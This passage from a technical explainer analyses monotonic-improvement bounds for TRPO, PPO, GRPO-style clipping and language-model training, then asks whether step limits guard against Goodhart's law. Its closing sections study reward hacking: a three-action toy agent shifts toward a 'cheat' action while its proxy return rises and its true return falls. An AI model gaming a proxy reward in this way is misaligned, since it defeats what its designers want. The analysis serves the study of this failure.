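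The average bounds do better, particularly if the agent plays "go" with probability $\alpha$ and doesn't change its policy in state 2. Each cell gives the guaranteed change and the largest step for which that change is positive.

| Measure of policy change | "go" and "bad" mixed in | Only "go" mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Largest TV distance | $\alpha-360\alpha^2$, up to 0.0028 | $\alpha-360\alpha^2$, up to 0.0028 |
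| Largest KL divergence | always negative | always negative |
| Average TV distance | $\alpha-180\alpha^2$, up to 0.0056 | $\alpha-18\alpha^2$, up to 0.056 |
| Average KL divergence (old to new) | about $\alpha-127\alpha^{1.5}$, up to 0.00006 | about $\alpha-12.7\alpha^{1.5}$, up to 0.0062 |
| Average TV distance with span | $\alpha-99\alpha^2$, up to 0.010 | $\alpha-9\alpha^2$, up to 0.11 |
| Exact change | $\alpha-9.9\alpha^2$, up to 0.10 | $\alpha/(1+0.9\alpha)$, always positive |

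The theorem of Schulman and colleagues gives the same result in both columns, because $\varepsilon$ includes the advantage of "bad" even when neither policy plays it. The average KL bound allows a small step where the KL form of the theorem allows none, because the penalty in the average KL bound also contains $\varepsilon_{\pi'}$, which shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$.

The KL form works once the old policy gives every action some probability. If the old policy plays "go" and "bad" with probability 0.1 each, and the update moves probability $\beta$ from "bad" to "good" in state 2, the surrogate gain is $0.99\beta$ and the KL divergence is about $5.6\beta^2$. The guaranteed change is then about $0.99\beta-1980\beta^2$, which is positive for $\beta$ up to 0.0005, compared with 0.0028 for the TV form. The KL form allows a smaller step because "bad" is rare, and moving a given amount of probability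 away from a rare action increases the KL divergence more than moving it away from a common one.

### Discount factors close to 1

With $\varepsilon=1$ the coefficient $C$ is 360 at $\gamma=0.9$, 39,600 at $\gamma=0.99$ and about 4 million at $\gamma=0.999$. One limit on the step holds in every problem, however large the advantages are. The surrogate gain is at most $2\alpha\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the penalty exceeds it whenever

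$$\alpha>\frac{1-\gamma}{2\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ the theorem therefore cannot guarantee any update that moves more than about 0.5% of the probability in some state.

Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, derive a similar limit with a smaller constant, $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$, and prove that at $\gamma=1$ this limit allows only the old policy. This case arises in training language models, where the reward often depends on the finished answer and researchers do not discount later words. Li and colleagues conclude that the theory no longer supplies the size of the limit in this case, so the user has to choose it, but they do not conclude that limiting the step is useless.

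For language models, Qi and colleagues replace the discount with a maximum response length of $T$ tokens. Their first penalty is $2\xi T(T-1)\alpha^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward and $T$ takes the place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\xi = 1$, the penalty stays below 0.01 only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.00007.

Qi and colleagues' second penalty, which they describe as tighter for long responses, is $4\xi$ times the TV distance summed over the tokens of a response, averaged over responses from the old model. But the surrogate gain is at most $2\xi$ times the same sum, so this bound can only limit how much worse an update makes the model and can never guarantee an improvement.

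## What practical algorithms keep of the guarantee

No one can compute the update in the trust-region theorem for a neural network, because it needs exact advantages and the largest KL divergence over all states. Its penalty also keeps every step tiny. Schulman and colleagues replaced all three with practical substitutes in trust region policy optimization (TRPO). TRPO keeps the surrogate objective and a bound on the distance between the new policy and the current one, but the proof does not hold with these substitutes.

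### From the theorem to TRPO

Schulman and colleagues first replace the theorem's penalty with a fixed limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence and maximize the surrogate under that limit. A penalty coefficient smaller than $C$ allows larger steps, but they found it hard to choose one that works reliably. Near the current policy, a penalized update moves twice as far when all advantages double, and the scale of the advantages changes as the agent improves. With a fixed limit, the step length does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

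A limit on the largest divergence would impose one constraint per state. TRPO limits the average instead:

$$\max_{\pi'}\ L_\pi(\pi')\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s))\big]\le\delta.$$

An average divergence of 0.01 over the visited states allows a divergence of 1 in one out of a hundred of them, and any divergence in states that the agent has not visited.

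The agent also has to estimate the advantages. In the "single path" version of TRPO, it runs the old policy and estimates each action's value as the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it. In the "vine" version, it picks some of the visited states, tries several actions in each, and follows each action with a short run. All the runs from one state use the same random numbers, so the differences between them come mostly from the actions. The vine estimates are much less noisy, but they require a simulator that can return to an arbitrary state.

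The paper describes plain averages over the sampled states, which do not match $d_\pi$ either. In a run of 1,000 steps, a plain average gives the last state the same weight as the first, but with $\gamma=0.99$ the last state should count about 23,000 times less.

To solve the constrained problem, TRPO approximates the surrogate by a straight line and the average KL divergence by a quadratic. Let $x$ be the change in the network's weights, $g$ the gradient of the surrogate, and $F$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence, which is called the Fisher information matrix. The problem becomes

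$$\max_x\ g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tfrac12x^\top Fx\le\delta,\qquad\text{with solution}\qquad x=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g.$$

For the walking robot, whose network has 8,206 weights, $F$ has 67 million entries. TRPO avoids forming this matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds $F^{-1}g$ from repeated products of $F$ with a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as one gradient. Ten products were enough, and Schulman and colleagues computed them on a tenth of the data, so finding $F^{-1}g$ takes about as much computation as one extra gradient.

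The two approximations can be inaccurate over a full step, so TRPO ends with a line search. The search starts with the full step and shrinks it until the surrogate has improved and the average KL divergence is within $\delta$. Without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

The line search checks the surrogate on the agent's existing batch, not the true return. It therefore accepts the kind of harmful update described in the previous section, in which the policy seldom plays "go" but always plays "bad" in the unvisited state 2. If "go" has probability 0.009, the surrogate rises and the measured KL divergence is 0.009, within the limit, but the return falls from 10 to 9.26.

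The direction $F^{-1}g$ is called the natural policy gradient and predates TRPO. With exact values in every state, it needs no step limit. The update then multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\alpha Q_\pi(s,a)}$ and rescales. This shifts probability towards the better actions in every state, so the new policy's average advantage is never negative, and by the performance difference lemma the return cannot fall for any $\alpha$. Nanda and Chen (2026), in *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration*, show that the method is exactly policy iteration with two kinds of smoothing. It chooses actions softly instead of greedily, and it uses an average of past action values instead of the latest ones. If $\alpha$ doubles every round and $\gamma=0.9$, their bound on the distance from the optimum shrinks by 5% per round. TRPO needs a step limit because it has data from only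 some states, and only estimates of the values there.

### The bound at the settings people use

Schulman and colleagues used $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$ in their locomotion and Atari experiments. If the largest advantage $\varepsilon$ is 1, the penalty coefficient $C$ is 39,600, as in the previous section, and the penalty for a KL divergence of 0.01 is 396. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and 100, so the theorem rules out only falls in return far larger than any that could occur.

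By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.01 means a total variation distance of at most 0.071, which limits the surrogate gain to $2\times0.071\times100\approx14$. The penalty is 28 times that limit. Rescaling the rewards does not help, because the gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

The gain shrinks with the square root of the KL divergence, while the penalty shrinks with the divergence itself. The two are equal at a divergence of about 0.000013, which is 784 times smaller than TRPO's limit. For a robot whose policy draws torque from a Gaussian distribution, a KL divergence of 0.01 lets the mean torque move by 0.14 standard deviations, while a divergence of 0.000013 lets it move by 0.005. An agent held to the smaller divergence would need about 28 times as many updates to move its weights as far as TRPO does. The walker's 200 million simulated steps would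 become 5.6 billion, and the guaranteed improvement from each update would still be no greater than zero.

All of this assumes that 0.01 limits the largest divergence, but TRPO limits the average divergence. Achiam and colleagues' bound for the average, given in the previous section, allows a fall of up to 1,400 times $\varepsilon_{\pi'}$ at these settings. It rules out a fall of 100 only if the new policy's average advantage is below 0.071 in every state.

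The updates can still be good when the guarantee is empty, because the theorem has to hold for even the worst problem with a given $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$. But without a useful guarantee, the evidence for $\delta=0.01$ has to come from experiments.

### TRPO's results

Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, with 200 updates each and up to a million simulated steps per update. They averaged five runs of each method. Both versions of TRPO solved all the tasks and found the best solutions. The natural policy gradient with a fixed penalty coefficient did well on cart-pole and swimming, but it never learned to hop or walk forward, even with the best of several step sizes. Two gradient-free methods did poorly on the larger networks. The comparison with the natural gradient is the most informative, because that method differs from single-path TRPO only in using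 a fixed penalty instead of a fixed limit.

The same experiments are the paper's evidence that an average can stand in for the maximum. The version that limits the maximum KL divergence learned somewhat more slowly, and Schulman and colleagues concluded that the two limits have a similar effect. But they could only run that version on cart-pole, with a linear policy of six parameters. The average and the maximum would differ if a policy changed in unvisited states while staying the same in visited ones, and a policy that small has little room to do so.

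TRPO learned to play seven Atari games from screen images, using a network of 33,500 weights. On Pong it matched deep Q-learning, an earlier method that learns action values (20.9 against 20.0). On Breakout its single-path and vine versions scored 10.8 and 34.2, far below deep Q-learning's 168. On Q*bert they scored 1,973.5 and 7,732.5. Each figure comes from one run, and according to the paper, results varied substantially between runs.

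Schulman and colleagues also write that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement". Their locomotion curves average five runs, so gains in some runs can hide a fall in another.

### Clipping in PPO

John Schulman and others introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in 2017 as a simpler replacement for TRPO. It needs only ordinary gradients. Let $\rho=\pi'(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$ be the ratio by which the new policy changes the probability of a sampled action, $\hat A$ the estimated advantage, and $\kappa$ the clip width, often 0.2. PPO maximizes the average over the batch of

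$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\,\hat A\big),$$

where clip moves any $\rho$ outside the interval to its nearest end.

If an action has a positive advantage, the objective rises with $\rho$ until $\rho=1.2$ and is flat after that. For example, if the old policy played "go" with probability 0.1, raising that probability above 0.12 doesn't increase the objective any further. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat once $\rho$ is below 0.8. The minimum matters when the ratio has moved the wrong way. If a good action has become much rarer, the gradient still raises its probability.

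PPO drops the second term of the improvement bound, which contains the total variation distance, and uses clipping instead to penalize large updates (Wang and Yang, 2026, *ExO-PPO*). Its objective does not measure how far the policy has moved overall or how much the distribution of states will shift.

There is still a connection to that distance, because

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi'(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[|\rho-1|\big].$$

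If every ratio in every state stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the TV distance would be at most 0.1 everywhere. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, a distance of 0.1 would again make the theorem's penalty $39{,}600\times0.1^2=396$.

However, clipping does not keep the ratios in that interval. It acts only on the sampled states and actions, and even there it only removes the incentive to go further. Because the samples share one set of weights, a gradient from one sample can push another sample's ratio past the limit, where the objective is flat and nothing pulls the ratio back. Wang and Yang list several fixes. Truly PPO and Trust Region-Guided PPO add a mechanism that draws the policy back. Clipping can fail as the number of gradient steps on the same data grows, so Early Stopping Policy Optimization ends the training on a batch once the ratios have moved too far.

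Wang and Yang keep the TV term in their theory and extend it to data from the last $M$ policies. Their bound compares the new policy's return with the average return of those $M$ policies. If the last three policies returned 6, 8 and 10, a new policy with a return of 9 beats the average of 8 but is worse than the latest policy.

### Tests of the surrogate and the trust region

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested how closely deep policy gradient methods follow their theory. They changed the policy's weights slightly and plotted the true return next to the surrogate objective, for example on a simulated humanoid. With many samples, the true return was a fairly smooth function of the weights, but its estimate looked jagged at the usual sample size. The surrogate was smoother, but a step that raised it did not reliably raise the return. With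 several orders of magnitude more samples, TRPO's update direction agreed with the true return much better, while PPO behaved rather differently.

According to *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019), the same work also found that the estimated gradients correlated poorly with the true gradient and with one another, and that the estimates became worse as training went on or the task became harder. According to *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), it also found that TRPO kept the average KL divergence within its limit, but that this did not enforce the limit on the maximum that the theorem needs. The cart-pole comparison in the TRPO paper could not test this on a neural network.

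PPO often scores higher than TRPO, but *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that most of this advantage in reward comes from many small additions in PPO's usual code, which papers leave out or mention only as side details. These additions also change how the algorithms behave. Comparing two standard implementations therefore reveals little about whether clipping is the better way to limit a step.

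### Guarantees with sampled gradients

Some researchers have tried to keep a guarantee under realistic conditions while accepting other drawbacks. Papini and colleagues guarantee monotonic improvement with high probability for REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm. They work with policies for which the gradient of the return changes no faster than a known rate $K$ as the weights change, and they show that Gaussian and softmax policies meet this condition.

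A short calculation shows how such a guarantee can work. Let $\hat g$ be the estimated gradient and suppose that its error is at most $e$. After a step $\alpha\hat g$, the return changes by at least

$$\alpha\,\|\hat g\|\big(\|\hat g\|-e\big)-\tfrac12K\alpha^2\|\hat g\|^2.$$

If the error $e$ is smaller than the norm of the estimate, $\|\hat g\|$, the best step is $\alpha=(1-e/\|\hat g\|)/K$ and the gain is at least $(\|\hat g\|-e)^2/(2K)$. If the error is larger, no step has a guarantee, and the agent needs more data. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so a gradient ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many runs. Papini and colleagues therefore choose the step size and the batch size together at every update.

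### Guarantees with fitted values

Eshwar and colleagues deal with the other gap, which is that the agent fits its action values with functions that may be unable to represent them. Their change is in the evaluation step. Write $T_\pi f$ for a one-step look-ahead from an estimate $f$ of the action values:

$$(T_\pi f)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[f(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that $\pi$ takes there. The usual methods look for an $f$ close to the true values $Q_\pi$. Eshwar and colleagues take the $f$ that lies farthest from the previous estimate $f_{\text{old}}$, among those in the function class that satisfy

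$$T_\pi f\ \ge\ f\ \ge\ f_{\text{old}}\qquad\text{for every state and action}.$$

The first inequality ensures that $f$ never exceeds $Q_\pi$. If looking one step ahead never lowers the estimate, repeated lookahead cannot lower it either, and repeated lookahead converges to $Q_\pi$. The second inequality ensures that the estimate never falls from one round to the next. Maximizing the distance pushes $f$ up towards $Q_\pi$. If the function class can represent every function, $f$ equals $Q_\pi$ and the method becomes ordinary policy iteration. The agent needs an initial $f$ that satisfies the first inequality, and $f=0$ does if no reward is negative.

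The underestimate can be far below the true value. In the two-state example under "stay" and "good", the four action values are 10, 10.1, 10 and 9. Suppose the function class must assign the same number $c$ to all four. An ordinary fit gives about 9.8. The constraint for "bad", which has a reward of 0, is $0.9c\ge c$, so the largest estimate that satisfies it is 0.

Reliable policy iteration (RPI) combines this evaluation with the usual greedy update. Conservative reliable policy iteration (CRPI) mixes a share $\alpha$ of the greedy policy into the current one, and Eshwar and colleagues prove a bound for that mixture. They draw the first state and action from a fixed distribution. Let $J$ be the return from there and $\bar f$ the average of $f$ over the same distribution. Let $\hat{\mathbb{A}}$ and $\mathrm{sp}(\hat f)$ be the policy advantage and the span computed from $f$ in place of the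 true values. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-\bar f\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\hat{\mathbb{A}}-\frac{\alpha\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}\,\mathrm{sp}(\hat f)\right)+\mathbb{E}\big[T_\pi f-f\big].$$

The first part is the safe policy iteration bound, with an extra $\gamma$ because the two policies share the first action. The last term is the average slack in the constraint, which is never negative. The algorithm picks the $\alpha$ that maximizes this bound or a slightly tighter version with one more step of lookahead.

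The left-hand side compares the new policy's return with the underestimate $\bar f$, whereas the earlier bounds compare it with the old policy's return. Eshwar and colleagues acknowledge this difference, which arises because the agent does not know the old return. In the single-number example, the return could fall from 10 to almost 0 without violating the guarantee. Only a lower bound on the return improves monotonically, and a poor function class can leave that bound very low. The algorithm can also stop making progress when no function in the class satisfies the constraints and improves on the last one. Eshwar and colleagues see this as a tradeoff for avoiding harmful updates.

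They also prove that CRPI's distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ rounds, down to a level that depends on the approximation error $\epsilon$. The constants are as large as those of safe policy iteration. With $\gamma=0.9$, rewards up to 1, and at least 0.002 of the discounted time in every state–action pair that matters, the level for an error of 0.01 is about 8,500, although no return exceeds 10.

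RPI, the simple version, did best in the experiments. The first task was an inventory problem with 50 states and 50 actions, in which 75 random features had to represent 2,500 action values. RPI reached the best policies on average over 100 runs. Conservative policy iteration and USPI had much more accurate value estimates but ended with worse policies. CRPI was competitive but varied more between runs. On a 50-state chain walk with 90 features, RPI again had the highest average, with CRPI close behind. The paper's introduction instead describes CRPI as often finding the better final policies on the chain walk.

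A third set of experiments added RPI's constraint to DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous control, as a penalty on the fitted values. Over five runs per task, this version scored 320 against DDPG's 200 on a walking robot and 632 against 565 on a running one. The fitted values mostly stayed below the observed returns, with small violations early in training. These runs all used the greedy-style update, so they do not test CRPI's per-step bound.

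### Step limits in language-model training

Many developers train language models with algorithms derived from PPO. In one of these, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to a prompt, and an automatic checker gives each a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the average reward of its group. GRPO clips the ratio $\rho$ of each token, the unit of text the model produces in one step.

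Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, extend the theorem of Schulman and colleagues to any f-divergence $D_f$, a family of distances that includes the TV distance, the KL divergence and others. For each one they look for the largest constant $C_f$ with $D_f\ge C_f\,\mathrm{TV}^2$, and the penalty becomes

$$\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{C_f(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_sD_f.$$

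For the KL divergence, $C_f$ is 2 by Pinsker's inequality. For the TV distance, $C_f$ is 1, so the penalty is proportional to the distance, not to its square as in the original theorem. The surrogate gain is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the TV distance, so the TV version cannot guarantee an improvement for any $\gamma$ above one third.

Cai and colleagues choose the size of the limit, which the theorem does not specify, so that the rule for a single sample starts to clip at a ratio of 0.8, as PPO does. For the KL divergence, this gives a limit of 0.22. If the divergence were that large in some state, the penalty at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$ would be about 4,400, while the return on the task cannot exceed 1.

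Their framework is more useful for comparing clipping rules. PPO treats the probability ratio of one sampled token as an estimate of the distance between two whole distributions, so it allows larger probability changes for common tokens than for rare ones. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 changes it by only 0.001 but gives a ratio of 2, which PPO clips. Lowering a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.75 is a change 150 times as large, but its ratio of 0.83 is inside the clipping interval.

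Newer rules depend on the token's old probability $p$. The table shows the ranges in which each rule does not clip, for a rare and a common token, with the radii that Cai and colleagues used.

| Rule | Limit | Token at 0.001 | Token at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO | $\rho$ from 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.0008 to 0.0012 | 0.72 to 1 |
| DAPO | $\rho$ from 0.8 to 1.26 | 0.0008 to 0.0013 | 0.72 to 1 |
| RIPO | $p(\rho-1)^2\le0.04$ | 0 to 0.0073 | 0.71 to 1 |
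| DPPO | $p\,\lvert\rho-1\rvert\le0.2$ | 0 to 0.201 | 0.70 to 1 |
| KL, weighted by $p$ | $p\,\lvert\ln\rho\rvert\le0.22$ | 0 to 1 | 0.70 to 1 |

Qi and colleagues, whose bounds for language models appear in the previous section, also proposed DPPO. The rules hardly differ for common tokens, but the last rule sets no limit for the rare token. In the experiments, all methods also clip the ratio at 0.5 and 10, and for rare tokens this cap is what limits the ratio. Limiting the change in each token's probability does not limit the sum of the changes either. If 50 tokens with probability 0.001 each become ten times as likely, the TV distance is 0.45.

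Cai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each rule and tested it on four mathematics and four programming benchmarks.

| Rule | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2 | 28.3 |
| GRPO | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| DPPO | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| RIPO | 40.5 | 57.2 |
| KL, weighted by $p$ | 41.5 | 59.7 |

The rule that restricted rare tokens least scored highest. With single-sample rules such as PPO's, the model's choice of tokens quickly became almost deterministic, and its scores stopped rising early. The weighted rules let it keep exploring for longer. The experiments therefore support changing the shape of the limit because doing so prolongs exploration, a reason unrelated to the lower bound.

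Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion from the advantages. If one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 7/8. If seven are correct, each has an advantage of 1/8. The rare correct response has more to teach, but its ratio also grows fastest and so reaches a fixed clip first. For a single prompt, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{\hat A/\lambda}$. Jia and colleagues therefore widen the clip in proportion to the advantage. With $m$ correct responses out of $k$, the upper clip width is

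$$\kappa(m)=\kappa_{\min}+(\kappa_{\max}-\kappa_{\min})\,\frac{k-m}{k-1}.$$

In one setting, the clip widths run from 0.003 to 0.005. These narrow widths still allow large changes in the probability of a long response, because they apply to the geometric mean of its token ratios. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a mean ratio of 1.005 makes the whole response $1.005^{1000}\approx147$ times as likely. The derivation concerns the ratio of the whole response, so it does not determine the size of the clip.

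On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, a small reasoning model scored 44.0% with the adaptive clip and 41.3% with a fixed one. With another model, Jia and colleagues took a checkpoint from step 600 of a fixed-clip run, just as the clip began to act often, and switched it to the adaptive rule. The ratios then stayed in line with the advantages, and the scores held up better than with the fixed clip, which suggests that the fixed clip caused the decline.

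Jia and colleagues quote the lower bound with the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. The model cannot affect which prompts it receives, so the state distribution is the same for every policy. The surrogate objective therefore equals the true return, and the inequality holds without a penalty. A shift in states can make the surrogate inaccurate only if each token is an action and the text so far is the state, as in the bounds of Qi and colleagues.

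## Which errors a step limit guards against

All the algorithms so far limit how far one update can move the policy. Training uses the surrogate objective as a proxy for the return, and the reward function as a proxy for what the designer wants. Whether the limit protects against Goodhart's law depends on which of these proxies the agent is over-optimizing.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe two uses of KL divergence, each guarding against a different error. In algorithms such as TRPO and PPO, a KL limit keeps the policy close to the one that collected the data, so that the advantage estimates stay reliable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model on a reward function learned from human judgements and penalize its KL divergence from the original model to limit the damage from errors in that reward function.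 Kwa and colleagues point out that RLHF already has accurate advantages, but its reward function is always somewhat wrong.

### The surrogate as a proxy

A step limit protects against Goodhart's law in the strict sense when a policy is optimized on a surrogate. The surrogate tracks the return only near the current policy. The limit keeps the optimizer in the region where the surrogate is accurate, and fresh data then provide a new surrogate that is accurate around the new policy.

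The two-state example shows this correction. Computed at the old policy ("stay" and "good"), the surrogate is the same for the best policy ("go" and "good") as for the worst ("go" and "bad"). Suppose the agent mixes in 5% of the worst policy. Its return rises slightly, from 10 to 10.025, and it now spends 4.5% of its discounted time in state 2, where it can measure that "bad" has an advantage of about −1. The new surrogate predicts a gain of 0.48 for a full switch to the best policy but only 0.01 for a full switch to the worst, so the two are no longer tied.

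### The reward as a proxy

Fresh data do not correct errors in the reward function in this way, because in every state the agent records the reward that the designer programmed. If the designer had mistakenly given "bad" a reward of 2, more visits to state 2 would only make the agent more certain that "bad" is worth 2.

The improvement theorems hold for any bounded reward function, so when an agent trains on a proxy reward, the guarantee covers its proxy return but not its true return. In the extreme case, if the designer reversed the sign of every reward, the proofs would still be valid and the return on the original reward would never rise.

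To see how much true return an update can lose, let $E(s,a)$ be the true reward minus the proxy reward, and let $J_E$ be the return that a policy would collect if $E$ were its reward. Since returns add up,

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi')-J_{\text{true}}(\pi)=\big[J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\big]+\big[J_E(\pi')-J_E(\pi)\big].$$

An improvement guarantee ensures that the first bracket is not negative. The second depends on how far the update moves the occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Suppose the total variation distance between the two policies is at most $\alpha$ in every state. The state distribution then moves by at most $\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, as in the derivation of safe policy iteration, and the change of actions adds at most $\alpha$. Together they come to $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. Moving that share of the agent's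 time from the state and action with the largest $E$ to those with the smallest costs at most $2\max|E|$ per unit, so

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi')-J_{\text{true}}(\pi)\ \ge\ -\frac{2\alpha\max|E|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Only differences in $E$ between states and actions matter. If the proxy is wrong by the same amount for every state and action, $J_E$ is the same for all policies, so the agent loses nothing by optimizing the proxy.

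The loss from a wrong reward is proportional to $\alpha$, whereas the penalty for the shift in states is proportional to $\alpha^2$. This is why a small step removes one problem and not the other. If the agent mixes in a share $\alpha$ of a target policy with policy advantage $\mathbb{A}$ on the proxy reward, the surrogate gain is $\alpha\mathbb{A}/(1-\gamma)$. For very small steps the shift in states becomes negligible, and the bound guarantees a true improvement only if

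$$\mathbb{A}>\frac{2\max|E|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The step size cancels out, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the policy advantage would have to exceed 200 times the largest reward error, however small the step.

Errors in the estimated advantages are also proportional to $\alpha$, as the section on the trust-region bound explained, but they behave differently over many updates. If each batch of data gives independent errors, some push the policy the wrong way and others the right way. Their sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates, while steady progress grows with the number itself. A persistent bias, such as that of a poorly fitted value network, does not cancel like this, and neither does $E$, which is the same at every update. After $K$ updates, the guaranteed limit on the loss of true return is

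$$\frac{2K\alpha\max|E|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Halving the step and doubling the number of steps leaves this limit unchanged. The loss also cannot exceed $2\max|E|/(1-\gamma)$, because a change of policy can at most shift all of the agent's time to different states. The accumulated limit reaches this maximum after $(1-\gamma)/\alpha$ updates. In the two-state example, the largest step for which the trust-region theorem guaranteed a gain was $\alpha=0.0028$. With that step and $\gamma=0.9$, the limit reaches the maximum after 36 updates.

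At TRPO's usual settings, the bound on how far the state distribution can shift is vacuous after a single update. A KL divergence of 0.01 allows a total variation distance of 0.071 between the old and new policies. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound on the total variation distance between their discounted state distributions is then about 7, but that distance can never exceed 1. The actual shift can also be large, because a small change in the policy can greatly change where the agent goes over a long horizon. Suppose that an agent always stayed in its starting state, and that after one update it leaves for good with probability 0.071 at each step. It then spends 88% of its discounted time in states it had never visited.

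### One hundred small steps towards the wrong action

The following problem has a single state and one decision, so the state distribution cannot shift and the surrogate is exact. The agent chooses between three actions, "idle", "work" and "cheat", with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards of 0, 1 and −2. It starts with probabilities 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001. At each step it multiplies each action's probability by $e^{0.1\times\text{proxy}}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the natural policy gradient update with a step size of 0.1.

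The KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is at most 0.005 at every step, half of TRPO's usual limit. (Hoeffding's lemma gives this figure as $0.1^2\times2^2/8$, and the actual divergence never exceeds about 0.0013.)

| Steps | Idle | Work | Cheat | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.548 | 0.449 | 0.0033 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
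| 40 | 0.135 | 0.820 | 0.045 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 60 | 0.016 | 0.701 | 0.283 | 1.27 | 0.13 |
| 80 | 0.001 | 0.251 | 0.748 | 1.75 | −1.25 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 1.96 | −1.87 |

The proxy return rises at every step, as a monotonic improvement guarantee requires, but the true return peaks at 0.73 after 39 steps and is below its starting value from step 61 on. Over the whole run, the proxy return rises by 1.86 and the error term $J_E$ falls by 3.83, so the true return falls by 1.97.

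The turning point comes from the agent's changing mixture of actions. For a small step of this kind, the change in true return is about 0.1 times the covariance between the proxy and the true reward over the actions that the current policy takes. Writing $p$ for the current probabilities, the covariance is

$$p_{\text{idle}}\,p_{\text{work}}-4\,p_{\text{idle}}\,p_{\text{cheat}}-3\,p_{\text{work}}\,p_{\text{cheat}}.$$

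Each term in the covariance compares two actions. The proxy and the true reward both rank "work" above "idle", but they rank "cheat" differently against each of these actions. At the start the agent almost never cheats, so the term comparing "work" and "idle" dominates and the covariance is 0.09. The covariance reaches zero at step 39 because the policy now gives more weight to the comparisons with "cheat", while both reward functions have stayed the same.

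Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in small problems with many states, including grids, trees and randomly generated transitions. They computed policies by value iteration from the known model, so limited data could not cause errors. For each true reward, they built a series of proxies by blending it with a second random reward, then optimized each proxy with increasing strength. The true return first rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

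Their explanation is geometric. The return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, and the occupancy measures of all policies form a solid with flat faces and corners. An optimizer that starts inside this solid and maximizes the proxy return moves straight in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the true return rises too. When the path hits a face, it has to follow that face, where the proxy return can keep rising while the true return falls. This explanation does not depend on the length of the agent's steps.

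### The case for protection, premise by premise

One can still argue that a step limit should help with a wrong reward:

1. The agent's estimates are valid near the current policy.
2. The reward function is also valid near the current policy.
3. Each update ends at a policy that someone has checked, so the next update can safely start there.

If all three hold, a chain of small steps never leaves the region where the reward can be trusted.

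The claim about estimates is sound because the agent builds each surrogate from the current policy's own data, so the surrogate's gradient at that policy matches the gradient of the return.

No such construction exists for the reward function, so the gradient of the proxy return need not match the gradient of the true return at the current policy. They can agree at the start because people usually design or learn a reward by looking at existing behaviour. In RLHF, the reward model trains on responses from the original model, and Kwa and colleagues describe the hope that its errors are small while the policy remains close to that model. In the three-action example, the average size of the reward error under the starting policy is only 0.0004, though the error for "cheat" is 4. The reward is valid near the starting policy in the sense that policies there rarely take the actions it gets wrong.

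The argument wrongly assumes that someone has checked each new starting point. After an update, the agent collects fresh data and re-estimates its advantages. This checks the estimates, but nobody checks the reward unless the designer arranges it. At step 60 of the example, the next update is as small as the others and the surrogate is still exact, but the last policy for which anyone compared the reward with the designer's wishes is 60 steps back.

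### A limit that moves with the policy

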